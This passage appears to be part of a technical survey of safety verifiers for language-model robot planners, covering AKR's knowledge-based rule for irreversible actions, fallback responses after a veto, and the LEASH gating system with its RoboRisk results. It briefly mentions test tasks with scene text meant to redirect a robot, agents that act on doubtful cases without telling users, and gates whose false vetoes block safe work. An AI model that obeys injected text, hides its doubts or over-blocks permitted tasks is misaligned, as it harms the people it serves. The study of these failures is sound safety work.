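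After each action, the program compares the expected effects with sensor measurements:

```
for each expected effect of the action:
    measurements verify it:      store "true"
    measurements refute it:      store "false"
    measurements are unclear:    store "unknown"
```

Suppose the rover puts a module on a stand. The program checks that the gripper has opened, the arm has withdrawn by at least 10 centimetres and the camera shows the module on the stand. If the stand is outside the camera's view, AKR stores "unknown", whereas a yes-or-no verifier would have to return a guess. Storing "unknown" can erase a fact that was known before the action. Such losses cannot occur in the setting of Bonet and Geffner's proof, where a known fact stays known.

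In the full simulation, sensor measurements were often inconclusive. They were conclusive for 78% of the effects of placing an object, 68% for picking one up and 41% for removing a module. But across all actions, only 0.26% of the conclusive results were wrong. An inconclusive measurement requires a later check, which takes time, but that delay is better than a false pass before an irreversible step.

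### The cheapest way to find out

When the planner proposes an irreversible action with unknown preconditions, AKR searches for the cheapest set of sensing actions that would settle all of them. If *U* is the set of unknown preconditions and *t* is the current time, the cost is

*c*\*(*U*, *t*) = the lowest total time of a sequence of sensing actions that covers *U* and starts each action before its deadline.

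If no such sequence exists, the cost is infinite. The number of unknown preconditions is small, so the program can simply try all the combinations. The main sensing actions are:

| Sensing action | Time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Read the equipment's status signals | 0 s | none |
| Ask a vision-language model about a camera image | 0.02 s | none |
| Read an item's serial plate | 5.7 s | none |
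| Put down a held item, read its plate, pick it up | 153.6 s | none |
| Ask Earth for permission | 308.5 s | 308.5 s before Earth sets |

The deadlines can determine the order. Suppose Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, so a request for permission has to start by 616.5 seconds. At 612 seconds, the rover needs both permission and a plate reading, which together take 314.2 seconds in either order. If it reads the plate first, it finishes at 617.7 seconds, too late to send the request. If it sends the request first, the reply arrives at 920.5 seconds, and the rover can then read the plate.

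Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the time needed to check unknown preconditions. The bound applies to any method that uses the same stored knowledge and never runs an irreversible action on an unknown precondition. AKR matches it exactly unless an ordinary action could have revealed the missing fact in less time. In the full simulation, AKR chose a set of checks before an irreversible action 19 times. In 17 cases, a single plate reading was enough, and no method covered by the bound could have taken less time. In the other two, AKR spent more than 150 seconds checking a held item, compared with a lower bound of 64.7 seconds.

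If AKR cannot settle the preconditions in time, the mission ends in a *certified hold*. This happens when Earth refuses permission, when the planner proposes the request too late or when *c*\* is infinite. The program identifies the blocked action, and the proof shows that no equally cautious method with the same knowledge could still execute that action during the mission. By contrast, an ordinary hold shows only that a prewritten procedure has run out of steps.

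A mission that ends in a certified hold may still have been achievable at the start. In one of three test runs with an early Earth-set, the language model proposed the request at 723.5 seconds, 107 seconds too late, and the run ended in a hold. In the other two, the request came in time and the repair was completed. The certificate also covers only the blocked action, so a repair that does not need that action might still have been possible.

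### When no sensor can tell the difference

The proof behind the certified hold requires every relevant fact, except permissions and facts covered by status signals, to have a sensing action with no deadline. Without one, even an excellent verifier can do little. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this limit for software agents in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. If nothing an agent can look up distinguishes a safe case from an unsafe one, the agent acts equally often in both until it asks somebody.

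In their experiments, a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for a named person, and the database contains one or two matching reservations. With one match, 36 language models cancelled in 80% of runs on average. With two matches, they cancelled in 79% of runs if the search tool returned only the first match, 54% if it returned one match and a count of two, and 20% if it listed both.

Three newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI never cancelled when the tool counted or listed two matches. When it returned only the first, they cancelled in 93% to 100% of runs. Adding a note that other matches might exist cut this to between 3% and 14%, but they also cancelled in fewer than 15% of runs when there was only one match. The note made them more cautious but didn't help them distinguish the two cases, so it reduced false passes but caused many false vetoes. A search tool that lists every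 match avoids both errors. For the car in the spray, the equivalent is a second sensor that works in the wet, rather than a stricter rule for reading the first one.

Zhao and colleagues would also let an agent act on an open question if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The agents they tested rarely did this. When they made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier models, those that had held back acted more often. But of the 12 that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user in at most half of those runs. Acting on assumptions works only if somebody notices a wrong assumption in time to undo the action, so AKR measures the effects of every action afterwards.

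### What the safety theorem assumes

The main safety result of Huang and colleagues is that, under the stated assumptions, all the preconditions of an irreversible action are true when AKR starts it. This holds for any planner and any inventory record, however wrong.

The proof shows step by step that the stored knowledge never contradicts the world. At the start, this knowledge contains only trusted facts. Sensing and clear verdicts on an action's effects add true values. An unclear verdict is recorded as "unknown", which cannot be wrong. Statements that an action does not affect keep their values in the world and in memory. Some facts, such as the state of a breaker, can change by themselves, so the program reads the status signals again before every action. When AKR starts an irreversible action, the stored knowledge lists every precondition as true, so every precondition is true.

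Each step relies on an assumption:

- Sensor readings and clear verdicts are correct.
- Actions change only what their descriptions list.
- Facts outside the status signals change only through the robot's actions.
- Nothing changes between the last status reading and the start of the action.

The first assumption covers the first link in the argument from a passed check to a safe action, that a condition judged true is true. The other three cover only part of the second link, because they keep the condition true until the action starts but not until it ends. The theorem doesn't cover the third link, that true preconditions make the action safe. If nobody has listed "no cable is caught on the module" as a precondition, the rover can tear out a cable even when all four assumptions hold.

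These assumptions suit an empty lunar outpost much better than a road. Cargo on a stand stays there unless the rover moves it, so a plate reading can remain valid for an hour. In traffic, the motorcycle moves on its own, and the car gets no automatic reading of the motorcycle's position just before the lane change. A car that used AKR's rule would still need the margins for sensing delay and action time.

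The model also assumes that a reversible action stops and changes nothing if it starts with a false precondition. But a real arm that reaches for a missing module might push something else off the shelf.

### Hazardous actions in the trials

Huang and colleagues tested the rules twice on the same 16 maintenance and delivery missions. In the first test, a search program planned the missions in a simple random model of the outpost. In the second, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planned them for a rover in a detailed physics simulation. The researchers counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and at least one of its preconditions was false.

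The main set of random trials varied how often the planner made faulty plans, record entries were false and sensors erred. With error-free sensors, AKR carried out no hazardous action in 21,000 trials, even when every relevant plan was faulty or every record entry was false. The K-replanner rule carried out none either. Under the FF-Replan rule, 7.4% to 8.3% of trials contained a hazardous action, depending on the planner's fault rate.

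The zero for AKR was to be expected, since the theorem's assumptions hold by construction in these 21,000 trials. It is good evidence that the program implements the method correctly, but it says little about real sensors. The failures of the FF-Replan rule are more informative. Over all 28,000 of its trials in this set, including those with sensor errors, 2,033 contained a hazardous action. Huang and colleagues replayed each one to find out what the robot had known about the false precondition:

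| Knowledge about the false precondition | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing had ever judged it | 1,405 | 69% |
| A measurement had been inconclusive | 616 | 30% |
| A false record entry had supplied it | 12 | 0.6% |

When a precondition was false, the robot had usually not checked it. Wrong records were rarely the cause, and none of the false preconditions came from the faults that the researchers had added to the plans. Without added faults, the search program made 1,938 plans with an irreversible action, and only 48 of them included sensing beforehand. Sensing was rare because the program returns the shortest valid plan, and under the optimistic rule a plan is valid without the check. A yes-or-no verifier would have had to guess in the 616 inconclusive cases.

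Another set of trials used the repair without a spare, with Earth refusing permission half the time. AKR waited for the answer in all 28,000 trials. Under the FF-Replan rule, the rover removed the module before the reply in 27,999 trials, and in 14,169 of those Earth would have refused.

The full simulation tests whether a language model proposes irreversible actions with unknown preconditions. Over 58 runs with AKR, the model made 19 such proposals in normal operation, and the researchers inserted four more. AKR withheld all 23, and none of the runs contained a hazardous action. Over 36 runs with the FF-Replan rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals. Eight were hazardous. In six of these the rover transferred cargo onto an occupied stand, and in two it removed a module from a powered unit.

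Six of those eight hazardous actions happened in runs where the researchers had inserted a premature action, so the language model alone caused two in 27 runs. The other 13 unverified actions happened to have true preconditions. Acting without checking was therefore right more often than not, but each of the six bad handovers left the cargo on the ground, where the rover cannot pick it up. On that mission, AKR completed five of seven runs and the FF-Replan rule completed two of nine.

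Letting a language model plan these missions helps when something happens that the prewritten procedures don't cover. On the seven missions with an unexpected fault or obstacle, AKR completed 20 of 21 runs. Two conventional systems, which both carry out their steps through PLEXIL, completed none and stopped to ask Earth for a new procedure. After engineers revised the procedures for six of these missions, one conventional system completed four of the six and the other completed all six. On routine deliveries, the conventional systems were much faster, with a median of about 465 seconds compared with 1,201 for AKR.

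### The time that caution costs

Huang and colleagues ran each of the three rules 27 times on the nine missions that involved an unexpected fault, an obstacle or a wrong record. The time ratio in the table is a run's duration divided by the duration of the fastest successful run of the same mission under any rule.

| | AKR | K-replanner rule | FF-Replan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 25 | 25 | 24 |
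| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Median time ratio | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Sets of checks before irreversible actions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Sets of checks before reversible actions | 0 | 21 | 0 |

Sensing before irreversible actions took 39.9 seconds in total under AKR and the same under the K-replanner rule. The K-replanner rule's 21 additional sets of checks added only 68.6 seconds of sensing over all 27 runs. Most of the rule's delay came from the extra driving and handling needed to get into position for a check.

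The same effect can make AKR slow. In one delivery, the record had the locations of three items mixed up, and the median run took 1,177 seconds with AKR but 412 with the FF-Replan rule. AKR required a plate reading, which takes 5.7 seconds but needs an empty gripper, and the language model had already had the rover pick up the cargo. The rover had to put the cargo back, read the plate and pick the cargo up again, which took about eight minutes. A planner that read the plate before picking up the cargo would have avoided nearly all of this delay. AKR determines which checks are necessary but leaves the order of the other actions to the planner.

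Checking everything can also stop a mission completely. In the random trials with error-free sensors, 328 runs under the K-replanner rule reached the limit on planner calls. In 319 of them, the rover did not know whether it was holding something, or what it was holding. It could not read a plate, because that requires an empty gripper. It could not put the item down either, because it must first know that a stand is free, which it learns by reading a plate. The researchers searched 30 of these situations exhaustively and found no valid plan in 29.

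AKR avoids this problem because putting an item on a stand is reversible. The rover may try a stand that is probably free, and if the stand is occupied, the only consequence is a failed attempt. None of AKR's trials with error-free sensors ran out of planner calls. Being optimistic about reversible actions therefore saves time and also allows some of the checks before irreversible actions, since those checks are only possible after an unverified step.

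### Sensor errors and a stopped clock

The theorem assumes correct measurements, so Huang and colleagues also ran trials in which sensors reported the wrong value at a fixed rate. AKR carried out no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1% to 2%. It did so in two of 1,000 trials at a 5% error rate and in four of 1,000 at 10%. Hazardous actions remain rare because an error is dangerous only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true.

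In the full simulation, 40 of 5,537 sensor values (0.72%) were wrong, well within the range without hazardous actions. However, the random trials drew each error independently, and shared causes such as glare make several readings wrong together. The Sun is always near the horizon at the lunar pole, and the simulation fixed it at 12 degrees. The error rate was 0.57% for plate readings and 4.7% for the camera that checks whether the gripper is holding something, although the camera's rate is based on three errors in 64 readings.

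The mission times exclude the language model's computing time, because the simulation stopped the mission clock during every call. The median planner call took 16.1 seconds. Calls in a typical run totaled 744 seconds with AKR, 1,080 with the K-replanner rule and 681 with the FF-Replan rule. With the clock running, a typical AKR mission would take roughly 1,700 seconds instead of 991. The ranking of the three rules by median time would probably stay the same, but more requests to Earth would come too late. In the test with the early Earth-set, one run in three missed the deadline even with the clock stopped.

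Counting this time would also change which checks rank as fastest. AKR's calculation allows 0.02 seconds for a camera question, the time needed to take the picture, but the model took 18.5 seconds to answer. A plate reading, at 5.7 seconds, would then be faster wherever both can settle the question. Slow planning does not weaken the safety theorem, because the final check comes after planning, but a slow check can, because the camera image is already 18.5 seconds old when the answer arrives. This delay hardly matters for cargo on a stand, but it would matter for anything that moves.

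### Degrees of reversibility

AKR sorts actions into two classes, but reversible actions can differ greatly in how much they cost to undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) therefore measures the cost of getting back to the earlier state. In one example, a shopping program, most steps cost 1 and returning an item costs 10. Putting an item in the cart never costs more than 1 to undo. If the program has placed the order and the item has already shipped, getting back to a full cart costs at least 12, because the program must return the item, search again and add it again. This cost has no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable each time the program tries to add it.

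Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent might ask a human before any action unless there is an acceptable upper limit on the time and resources needed to undo it. The lunar delivery shows why this limit matters. AKR allowed the cargo to be picked up without a check because that action was reversible, but putting it back, reading the plate and picking it up again took about eight minutes.

Some reversible actions can also go wrong in ways that the rover cannot undo. It dropped an item in 10 of 196 attempts to pick up or put down an object, and five of the AKR runs failed because an item ended up where the rover could not reach it. AKR classifies these actions as reversible because its definition covers only their intended effects. Canonaco and colleagues' stricter definition requires every possible outcome to be reversible, so an action that may drop the item would not qualify. Reclassifying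 it would not help much, because an item can slip even when all the preconditions are true, and more checking beforehand would take time without preventing the drop. Huang and colleagues instead plan to give the rover a way to pick things up from the ground.

The stakes can also be too high for a single check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, compare the cost of a wrong action with the cost of giving up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stand is occupied, and a free plate reading is wrong 0.57% of the time. After a reading of "free", the chance that the stand is occupied is about 1 in 1,570. If giving up costs 1, the best choice depends on the cost of a bad handover:

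| Cost of a bad handover | Best choice |
|---|---|
| below about 1.05 | go ahead without checking |
| between 1.05 and 1,570 | check, then go ahead if the stand reads as free |
| above 1,570 | give up without checking |

In the first row, the check is useless because even a reading of "occupied" would not justify giving up. In the last row, the risk is still too high after a reading of "free", so the rover would need a more reliable sensor or a second, independent reading. AKR has no upper limit on the stakes for which one reading is enough proof.

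### Committing to a plan only on grounded facts

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes Active Epistemic Control (AEC), which also separates observation from prediction. One store holds *grounded facts* that the robot has observed, and a second holds a model's predictions, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. AEC applies the strict rule to a whole plan instead of to single irreversible actions.

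Suppose the task is to cool an apple and put it in the microwave. A language model proposes several plans, each with preconditions such as "the apple is on the table". For every unknown precondition, a prediction model estimates the probability that it is true. If the estimate is close to 50%, or if the model's uncertainty is high, the agent goes and looks, then records the result as a grounded fact. Otherwise, it stores the prediction and discards the plans that conflict with it. A verifier accepts the best remaining plan only if its preconditions are grounded facts or follow from them by fixed rules.

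A wrong prediction can therefore make the agent discard a good plan, but it cannot get a bad plan accepted. Qu turns this into an error bound. If the verifier is sound, then

P(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − the sum of the error probabilities of all the facts observed after the start.

With five such facts, each wrong at most 1% of the time, the plan is feasible with probability at least 95%. The formula does not include the predictions.

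As printed, the algorithm uses its two stores inconsistently. When choosing plans, it treats a confident prediction as settling a precondition, so the agent never checks the fact. The final verifier, however, ignores predictions and rejects the plan unless the fact follows from something grounded. AKR handles this better because, when a fact is missing before an irreversible action, it immediately searches for the check that uses the fewest resources.

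AEC completed 98.7% of 134 simulated household tasks, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier system, a difference of less than one task. Removing the final verifier raised the failure rate from 2% to 9%, while removing the rule for choosing between looking and predicting raised it to only 4%.

AEC gives weaker protection for irreversible actions than AKR. It checks preconditions when it accepts the plan, but a fact may change before a later action that depends on it. A monitor triggers replanning if an action fails or an observation contradicts a remaining precondition, but after an irreversible action that can be too late. Qu notes that a query may also be irreversible, and AEC carries out its queries before the verifier has accepted any plan. An agent that has to break a seal to see what is in a box would need to apply AKR's strict rule to that query.

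## What happens after a veto

A veto leaves the controller without an approved action, often while the robot is still moving. If the verifier blocks the lane change because of the motorcycle, the car keeps approaching the stopped van until the controller does something else. That next action has its own execution conditions and can be more dangerous than the one the verifier blocked.

Controllers have six main responses, and many systems combine several of them:

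| Response | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | keep an arm still | staying put is safe for as long as the hold lasts |
| Run a fallback | brake in the lane | the fallback is still possible at the current position and speed |
| Substitute a corrected action | carry a cup around a laptop instead of over it | the component that makes the correction is good at choosing actions |
| Replan | request a new plan | the plan arrives in time and avoids the original problem |
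| Ask a person | hand over to a remote operator | the operator responds before the situation gets worse |
| End the task | put down the load and report why | the robot can reach a safe final state |

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes four responses, in a fixed order, for when every candidate action is vetoed. A learned model ranks up to 16 candidates, and eight fixed checks remove any that would, for example, hit an obstacle or exceed a joint limit. If none is left, the robot brakes to a stop. It then backs up to the last state in which some candidate passed, requests a larger and more varied set of candidates, and finally calls a human operator. The robot is meant to go through these responses until one succeeds. Stopping alone can't count as success, because the stop is supposed to be always available and the robot would never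 reach the second response.

### Why blocking alone can be dangerous

A car that stops in a motorway lane is an obstacle to the traffic behind it. A following driver who is travelling at 30 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. Braking may still be better than hitting the van, but the controller has to compare the risk of hitting the van with the risk of being hit from behind.

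If a person asks a robot arm for the hot pan it is holding, a good verifier blocks the handover. But if the controller then only keeps the arm still, the hot pan stays next to the person. The controller needs another action, such as setting the pan down on a heatproof surface, and the verifier has to be able to approve that action.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) notes that a vessel cannot always stop to wait for help, and that stopping can increase the risk. It cites experiments on automated inland vessels in which operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. A car at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres in that time. Asking a person is therefore useful only if the robot has something safe to do in the meantime.

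Christensen and colleagues built a short fallback manoeuvre for this interval. After an alarm, a program draws up to 15 short, straight paths over open water on the camera image. A vision-language model chooses one of them or has the vessel hold its position. The vessel then moves at one knot, about 10 metres in 20 seconds, until the alarm clears or the operator takes over with a joystick. In tests on harbour images, the model's choices agreed with human judgements better than those of rules based on geometry alone, and took the vessel further from fires that the researchers had added to real photographs.

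If the model times out, gives an invalid answer or has no path to choose from, the vessel holds its position and notifies the operator. This default is easy to predict, but it may be wrong next to a burning boat, so the system needs a separate check that holding position is safe.

A controller can also look safe because it rarely does anything, so Zhong and colleagues want every collision rate reported with how often the robot used each fallback. In their simulated tests, a robot that picked randomly among the actions that passed the fixed checks had collisions in 7% of episodes, compared with 9% for a robot that used the learned ranking without those checks. But the random robot completed only 31% of its tasks and got stuck in 22%.

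### Keeping the fallback within reach

A fallback that is available when the planner starts working may be gone by the time the planner finishes. Suppose the car is 25 metres behind the stopped van, travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it can keep its speed for only 1.5 seconds:

longest wait = (distance to the obstacle − braking distance) / speed

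If the planner needs two seconds, the car has to start braking before the new plan arrives. Slowing down early gives the planner more time. At 5 metres per second, the braking distance is 2.5 metres and the car can wait up to 4.5 seconds, three times as long as at its original speed.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) applies this principle to a drone controller. A fast program compares each observation with records of normal flights. If an observation looks unfamiliar, a slower language model decides whether the drone should continue or land in one of several recovery areas, such as a car park or a field.

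The controller plans a path to every recovery area, and all these paths must share their first part:

*u*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + *k*) = *u*<sub>j</sub>(*t* + *k*) for every step *k* during the wait and every pair of recovery paths *i* and *j*

Here *u* is the command to the motors. While the language model runs, the drone flies the shared part, so every option is still available when the answer arrives. In practice, this usually slows the drone down. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the controller can find such paths at the start, at least one recovery always remains possible. They also prove that the drone reaches the area the language model chooses within a fixed time.

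In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the chosen area. A controller that planned fallbacks but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that planned a recovery only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

The guarantee depends on a correct upper limit for the delay. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds. In timing tests for the real drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At the simulated drone's average speed of about 2.5 metres per second, it would travel 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. Current models are faster or slower depending on how much they reason, but a call over a network never has a firm upper limit. The controller therefore needs a default recovery that starts when the allowed time runs out, which Sinha and colleagues leave to future work.

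Zhong and colleagues protect the fallback by approving an ordinary action only if the robot can still brake safely from the state in which the action ends. For a car at 10 metres per second, a one-second action requires 10 clear metres for the action and another 10 for braking. If the robot can stop safely at the start, it can therefore stop safely after every approved action. This argument fails if an obstacle enters the space reserved for braking, so the reserved space needs a margin for moving objects.

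### A small verifier that calls a large planner

Large models are too slow to replan after every action, so their plans can go out of date. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SV-VLA, a robot-arm controller that uses a small verifier to decide when a new plan is needed.

The planner is a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and an instruction directly into motor commands. One call takes 1.37 seconds and produces 64 actions. The verifier is a much smaller network that takes 0.08 seconds. It combines the newest image with the planner's internal summary of the scene and task, and predicts a reference action *a*′ that would suit the current situation. The controller then compares *a*′ with the planned action *a*:

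```
difference = sum of |a' - a| over all parts of the command, scaled to 0...1
if difference <= 0.2: run a
else: discard the rest of the plan and call the large planner
```

Suppose the plan is to lift a bowl, but the gripper has failed to grasp it. The newest image shows the bowl still on the table, so the reference action differs from the planned one. The planner then makes a new plan to retry the grasp.

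This check tests only whether two models agree, so it passes an unsafe action, such as carrying a knife over a person's hand, if both models select it.

On three sets of simulated tasks, the large planner succeeded 96.0% of the time when it made a new plan every 8 actions. With 64 actions per plan and no checks, success fell to 79.5%. SV-VLA reached 90.9% with the same long plans. Computing time per episode was 15.9 seconds with short plans, 5.7 with long unchecked plans and 8.8 with SV-VLA.

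Wang and colleagues then changed individual parts of the system on the tasks that involve spatial relations. Speed is relative to planning every 8 actions:

| Version | Success | Speed | Average actions per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan every 8 actions, no checks | 93.0% | 1.00 | 8 |
| New plan every 64 actions, no checks | 68.0% | 3.22 | 64 |
| SV-VLA, threshold 0.2 | 83.0% | 2.49 | 37.2 |
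| SV-VLA, threshold 0.1 | 83.1% | 2.17 | 28.0 |
| SV-VLA, threshold 0.4 | 77.4% | 2.60 | 40.5 |
| Verifier without the planner's summary | 73.7% | 1.46 | 24.9 |
| Verifier without the current image | 63.7% | 1.19 | 13.1 |
| Verifier's own actions, no replanning | 15.5% | 3.13 | 64 |

The last row tests substituting a corrected action. When the robot ran the verifier's reference actions directly, it succeeded in only 15.5% of the tasks. The verifier was good enough to detect that a plan no longer fitted but much too weak to control the arm. A component that can justify a veto may therefore be unable to choose a good replacement.

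When the verifier did not receive the current image, the robot was less successful than with no verifier, even though the verifier triggered a new plan every 13 actions on average. Frequent replanning evidently does not help if it happens at the wrong moments, such as in the middle of a good grasp. A stricter threshold of 0.1 also led to more replanning without clearly improving success.

The published numbers don't make fully clear how often the verifier ran. Wang and colleagues describe a check before every action after the first, but report an average of only 13.3 checks per episode. The version with short plans made 14.5 plans per episode, or up to 116 actions. Checking 116 actions at 0.08 seconds each would take more than nine seconds and cancel out the time SV-VLA saves. On a real arm, the controller would also need to hold the arm safely for the 1.4 seconds each new plan takes.

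### What the planner is told

After a veto, LLM-RCO discards its plan and requests another. If the request doesn't explain what went wrong, a language model may propose the same action again. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an explanation helps.

Their system, also called CAPE, has a language model plan household tasks one step at a time. If a step violates a precondition, the system adds an error message to the prompt and asks for a corrective action. The shortest message only reports a failure. A longer one names the action and the object, and the most detailed gives the cause, for example that the robot has no free hand. Raman and colleagues compared these messages with *re-sampling*, which tries the model's next most likely actions without giving it information about the error.

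They tested 100 tasks in seven simulated homes. An error counted as resolved if the plan got past the failed step before the next error:

| Information after a failed step | Errors resolved | Errors unresolved | Fully executable plans | Plans judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (re-sampling) | 202 | 5,168 | 76.4% | 38.9% |
| The step failed | 191 | 553 | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| The action and object that failed | 217 | 436 | 97.9% | 42.2% |
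| The cause | 214 | 292 | 98.3% | 42.6% |
| The cause, with three solved examples | 396 | 225 | 98.6% | 47.0% |

Re-sampling resolved about 4% of its errors, compared with 64% for the most informative prompt. The number of unresolved errors overstates the difference, because re-sampling makes many attempts at the same step. But reporting the failure alone made nearly all plans executable, and also reporting its cause added little in the simulator.

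Naming the cause of a failure mattered more on a real four-legged robot with one arm. With the bare failure message, 75% of plans were executable and people judged 18% correct. When the cause was named, all plans were executable and people judged 32% correct. Adding the solved examples raised the share judged correct to 45%. The robot often had to stand up or free its only hand before it could act, which is hard to guess from "task failed". These figures come from only 12 combinations of task and room.

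An executable plan can still be useless. Even the best prompts produced plans that people judged incorrect about half the time. A planner that receives only error messages can learn to satisfy the verifier without getting closer to the goal.

*Household Task Planning with Multi-Objects State and Relationship Using Large Language Models* (Aoyama, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) moves the check to before the action. The system gives a language model a written description of the home and asks whether the preconditions of the next step hold. If they don't, the system uses another prompt to ask which ones are unmet, and the planner uses the answer to write a new step. The algorithm runs this step without checking it, so it can execute a bad correction.

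Aoyama and colleagues tested the system with and without the check on 312 tasks that involve switching or opening things and 103 that involve moving things. They tried two models and two ways of splitting up the prompts:

| Model and prompts | Switching and opening: without / with check | Moving: without / with check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, single prompt | 61.5% / 62.5% | 47.6% / 46.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, several prompts | 69.6% / 75.0% | 43.7% / 40.8% |
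| GPT-4o, single prompt | 76.0% / 78.8% | 68.0% / 73.8% |
| GPT-4o, several prompts | 87.2% / 89.4% | 79.6% / 81.6% |

The check helped in six of the eight comparisons, but most of the gains were small. The two-point gain in the bottom right cell is two tasks, and the smaller model did slightly worse on moving tasks with the check than without it.

With GPT-4o and several prompts, 11.7% of the moving tasks failed because an action could not run, both with and without the precondition check, whose main purpose is to prevent such failures. On the switching tasks, the benefit came mostly from avoiding unnecessary steps, such as turning on a lamp that was already on. The simulator also gave the system perfect information about the home, whereas a real robot would have perception errors in addition to the language model's mistakes.

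A wrong explanation for a veto can be worse than none. If the verifier reports that the hand is full when it is empty, the planner will try to put down an object that isn't there. Including the sensor evidence with the explanation would help, because the planner could then propose checking the hand again instead of a correction.

### Separate checks on the task, the action and the release

The systems described so far have one verifier with one kind of veto. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses three checks with different powers. It supervises general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, that control a robot arm.

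| Gate | When it runs | What it examines | Score needed to pass | Effect of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task gate | before planning | the instruction and camera images | above 0.5 | ends the task |
| Action gate | before each action or skill | the proposed action in the current scene | above 0.5 | planner proposes something else |
| Commit gate | during a long skill, before the gripper opens or pours | the operation about to happen | above 0.3 | planner chooses a safer action or stops |

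The scores come from a *decision model*, which returns a number instead of text in response to a fixed question. The default model, Jev, takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds per call, compared with about 12 for GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model that Zhu and colleagues also tried as a reviewer. All three gates and the planner receive the same 13 safety rules, such as that the robot should not carry open drinks over electronics.

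Suppose a user asks the robot to put a cup of water on a coaster, and a laptop is in the way. The task gate approves the request because the goal is harmless. The action gate blocks a path over the laptop, so the planner proposes a detour. Before the gripper opens above the coaster, the commit gate checks that the surface is still free.

Only the task gate and the planner can end a task. Zhu and colleagues chose not to let the other two gates do this, because the decision models reason less well than the planner. False vetoes also add up over a task with many checks. If every false veto ended the task, many safe tasks would fail, but a planner that can try another route may still complete most of them.

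The commit gate has the lowest threshold, although it guards the operations that are hardest to undo. AKR, by contrast, applies its strictest rule to irreversible actions. A lower threshold may make sense for an arm that has to put something down, because blocking every release leaves it holding the object. But that requires comparing each release with the safest alternative, which is impossible with a single fixed threshold.

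### Harm with and without the gates

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on RoboRisk, their own set of 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks for a real arm. Some tasks have a harmful goal, such as putting a phone in water. In others, the goal is harmless but the obvious way to reach it is harmful, or a hazard appears while the arm is moving. The rest include text in the scene meant to redirect the robot, or require it to remember a warning from an earlier instruction.

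People judged each run as harmful, as a safe success or as safe but incomplete. "Harmful" includes situations that would probably have caused damage, such as carrying a knife over a hand. For tasks with a harmful goal, refusing counts as a safe success. Each simulated result is based on 276 runs and each result on the real arm on 13:

| Planner | Setting | Harm: without / with LEASH | Safe success: without / with LEASH |
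|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | simulation | 11.23% / 0.00% | 78.99% / 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | simulation | 18.48% / 1.45% | 72.10% / 78.62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | simulation | 61.23% / 12.68% | 23.19% / 51.09% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | simulation | 9.06% / 5.80% | 75.00% / 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | real arm | 15.38% / 0.00% | 69.23% / 84.62% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | real arm | 38.46% / 0.00% | 46.15% / 84.62% |
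| Claude Opus 5.5 | real arm | 23.08% / 0.00% | 53.85% / 84.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | real arm | 15.38% / 0.00% | 61.54% / 84.62% |
| Grok 4.7 | real arm | 76.92% / 38.46% | 23.08% / 53.85% |

Without LEASH, harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. With it, they fell for every planner, and safe successes rose. The simulated results are strong evidence that LEASH as a whole reduces harm on these tasks. The zero harm rates on the real arm are much weaker evidence, because a robot that causes harm in one run out of five would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 runs without harm.

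The gates' own contribution is less clear. The planners without LEASH did not receive the safety rules, so the comparison changes both the rules and the gates. With Jev, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful goals in simulation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had received the rules, refused the rest themselves. A test with the rules but without the gates would separate the two effects.

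The action and commit gates had accuracies above 99.9% for these two planners, but Zhu and colleagues could label only the actions that the gates approved, since blocked actions never ran. A gate that approved everything would also score 99.9% if the planner proposed one unsafe action in a thousand. The accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how many dangerous actions the gates stop, and no evidence of how many safe ones they block.

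Some results suggest false vetoes. On simulated tasks with a dangerous obvious route, LEASH cut GPT-6 Astra's harm rate from 31.75% to zero, but safe successes rose only from 57.14% to 60.32%, so incomplete runs replaced most of the harmful ones. With the slower GPT-6 Luna as reviewer, the same planner completed 87.30% of these tasks safely. On the memory tasks, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm even without LEASH, and adding LEASH reduced its safe successes from 66.67% to 48.89%.

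LEASH also did not help Gemini 4 Argon with hazards that appeared during a movement. The model's harm rate on these tasks was 17.78% without LEASH and 20.00% with it, a difference of one run. The commit gate checks only gripper openings and pouring, so nothing interrupts the arm if a hand appears under a moving knife. Interrupting it would require a condition that the controller checks throughout the movement, and a gate that takes 1.5 seconds is too slow for that.

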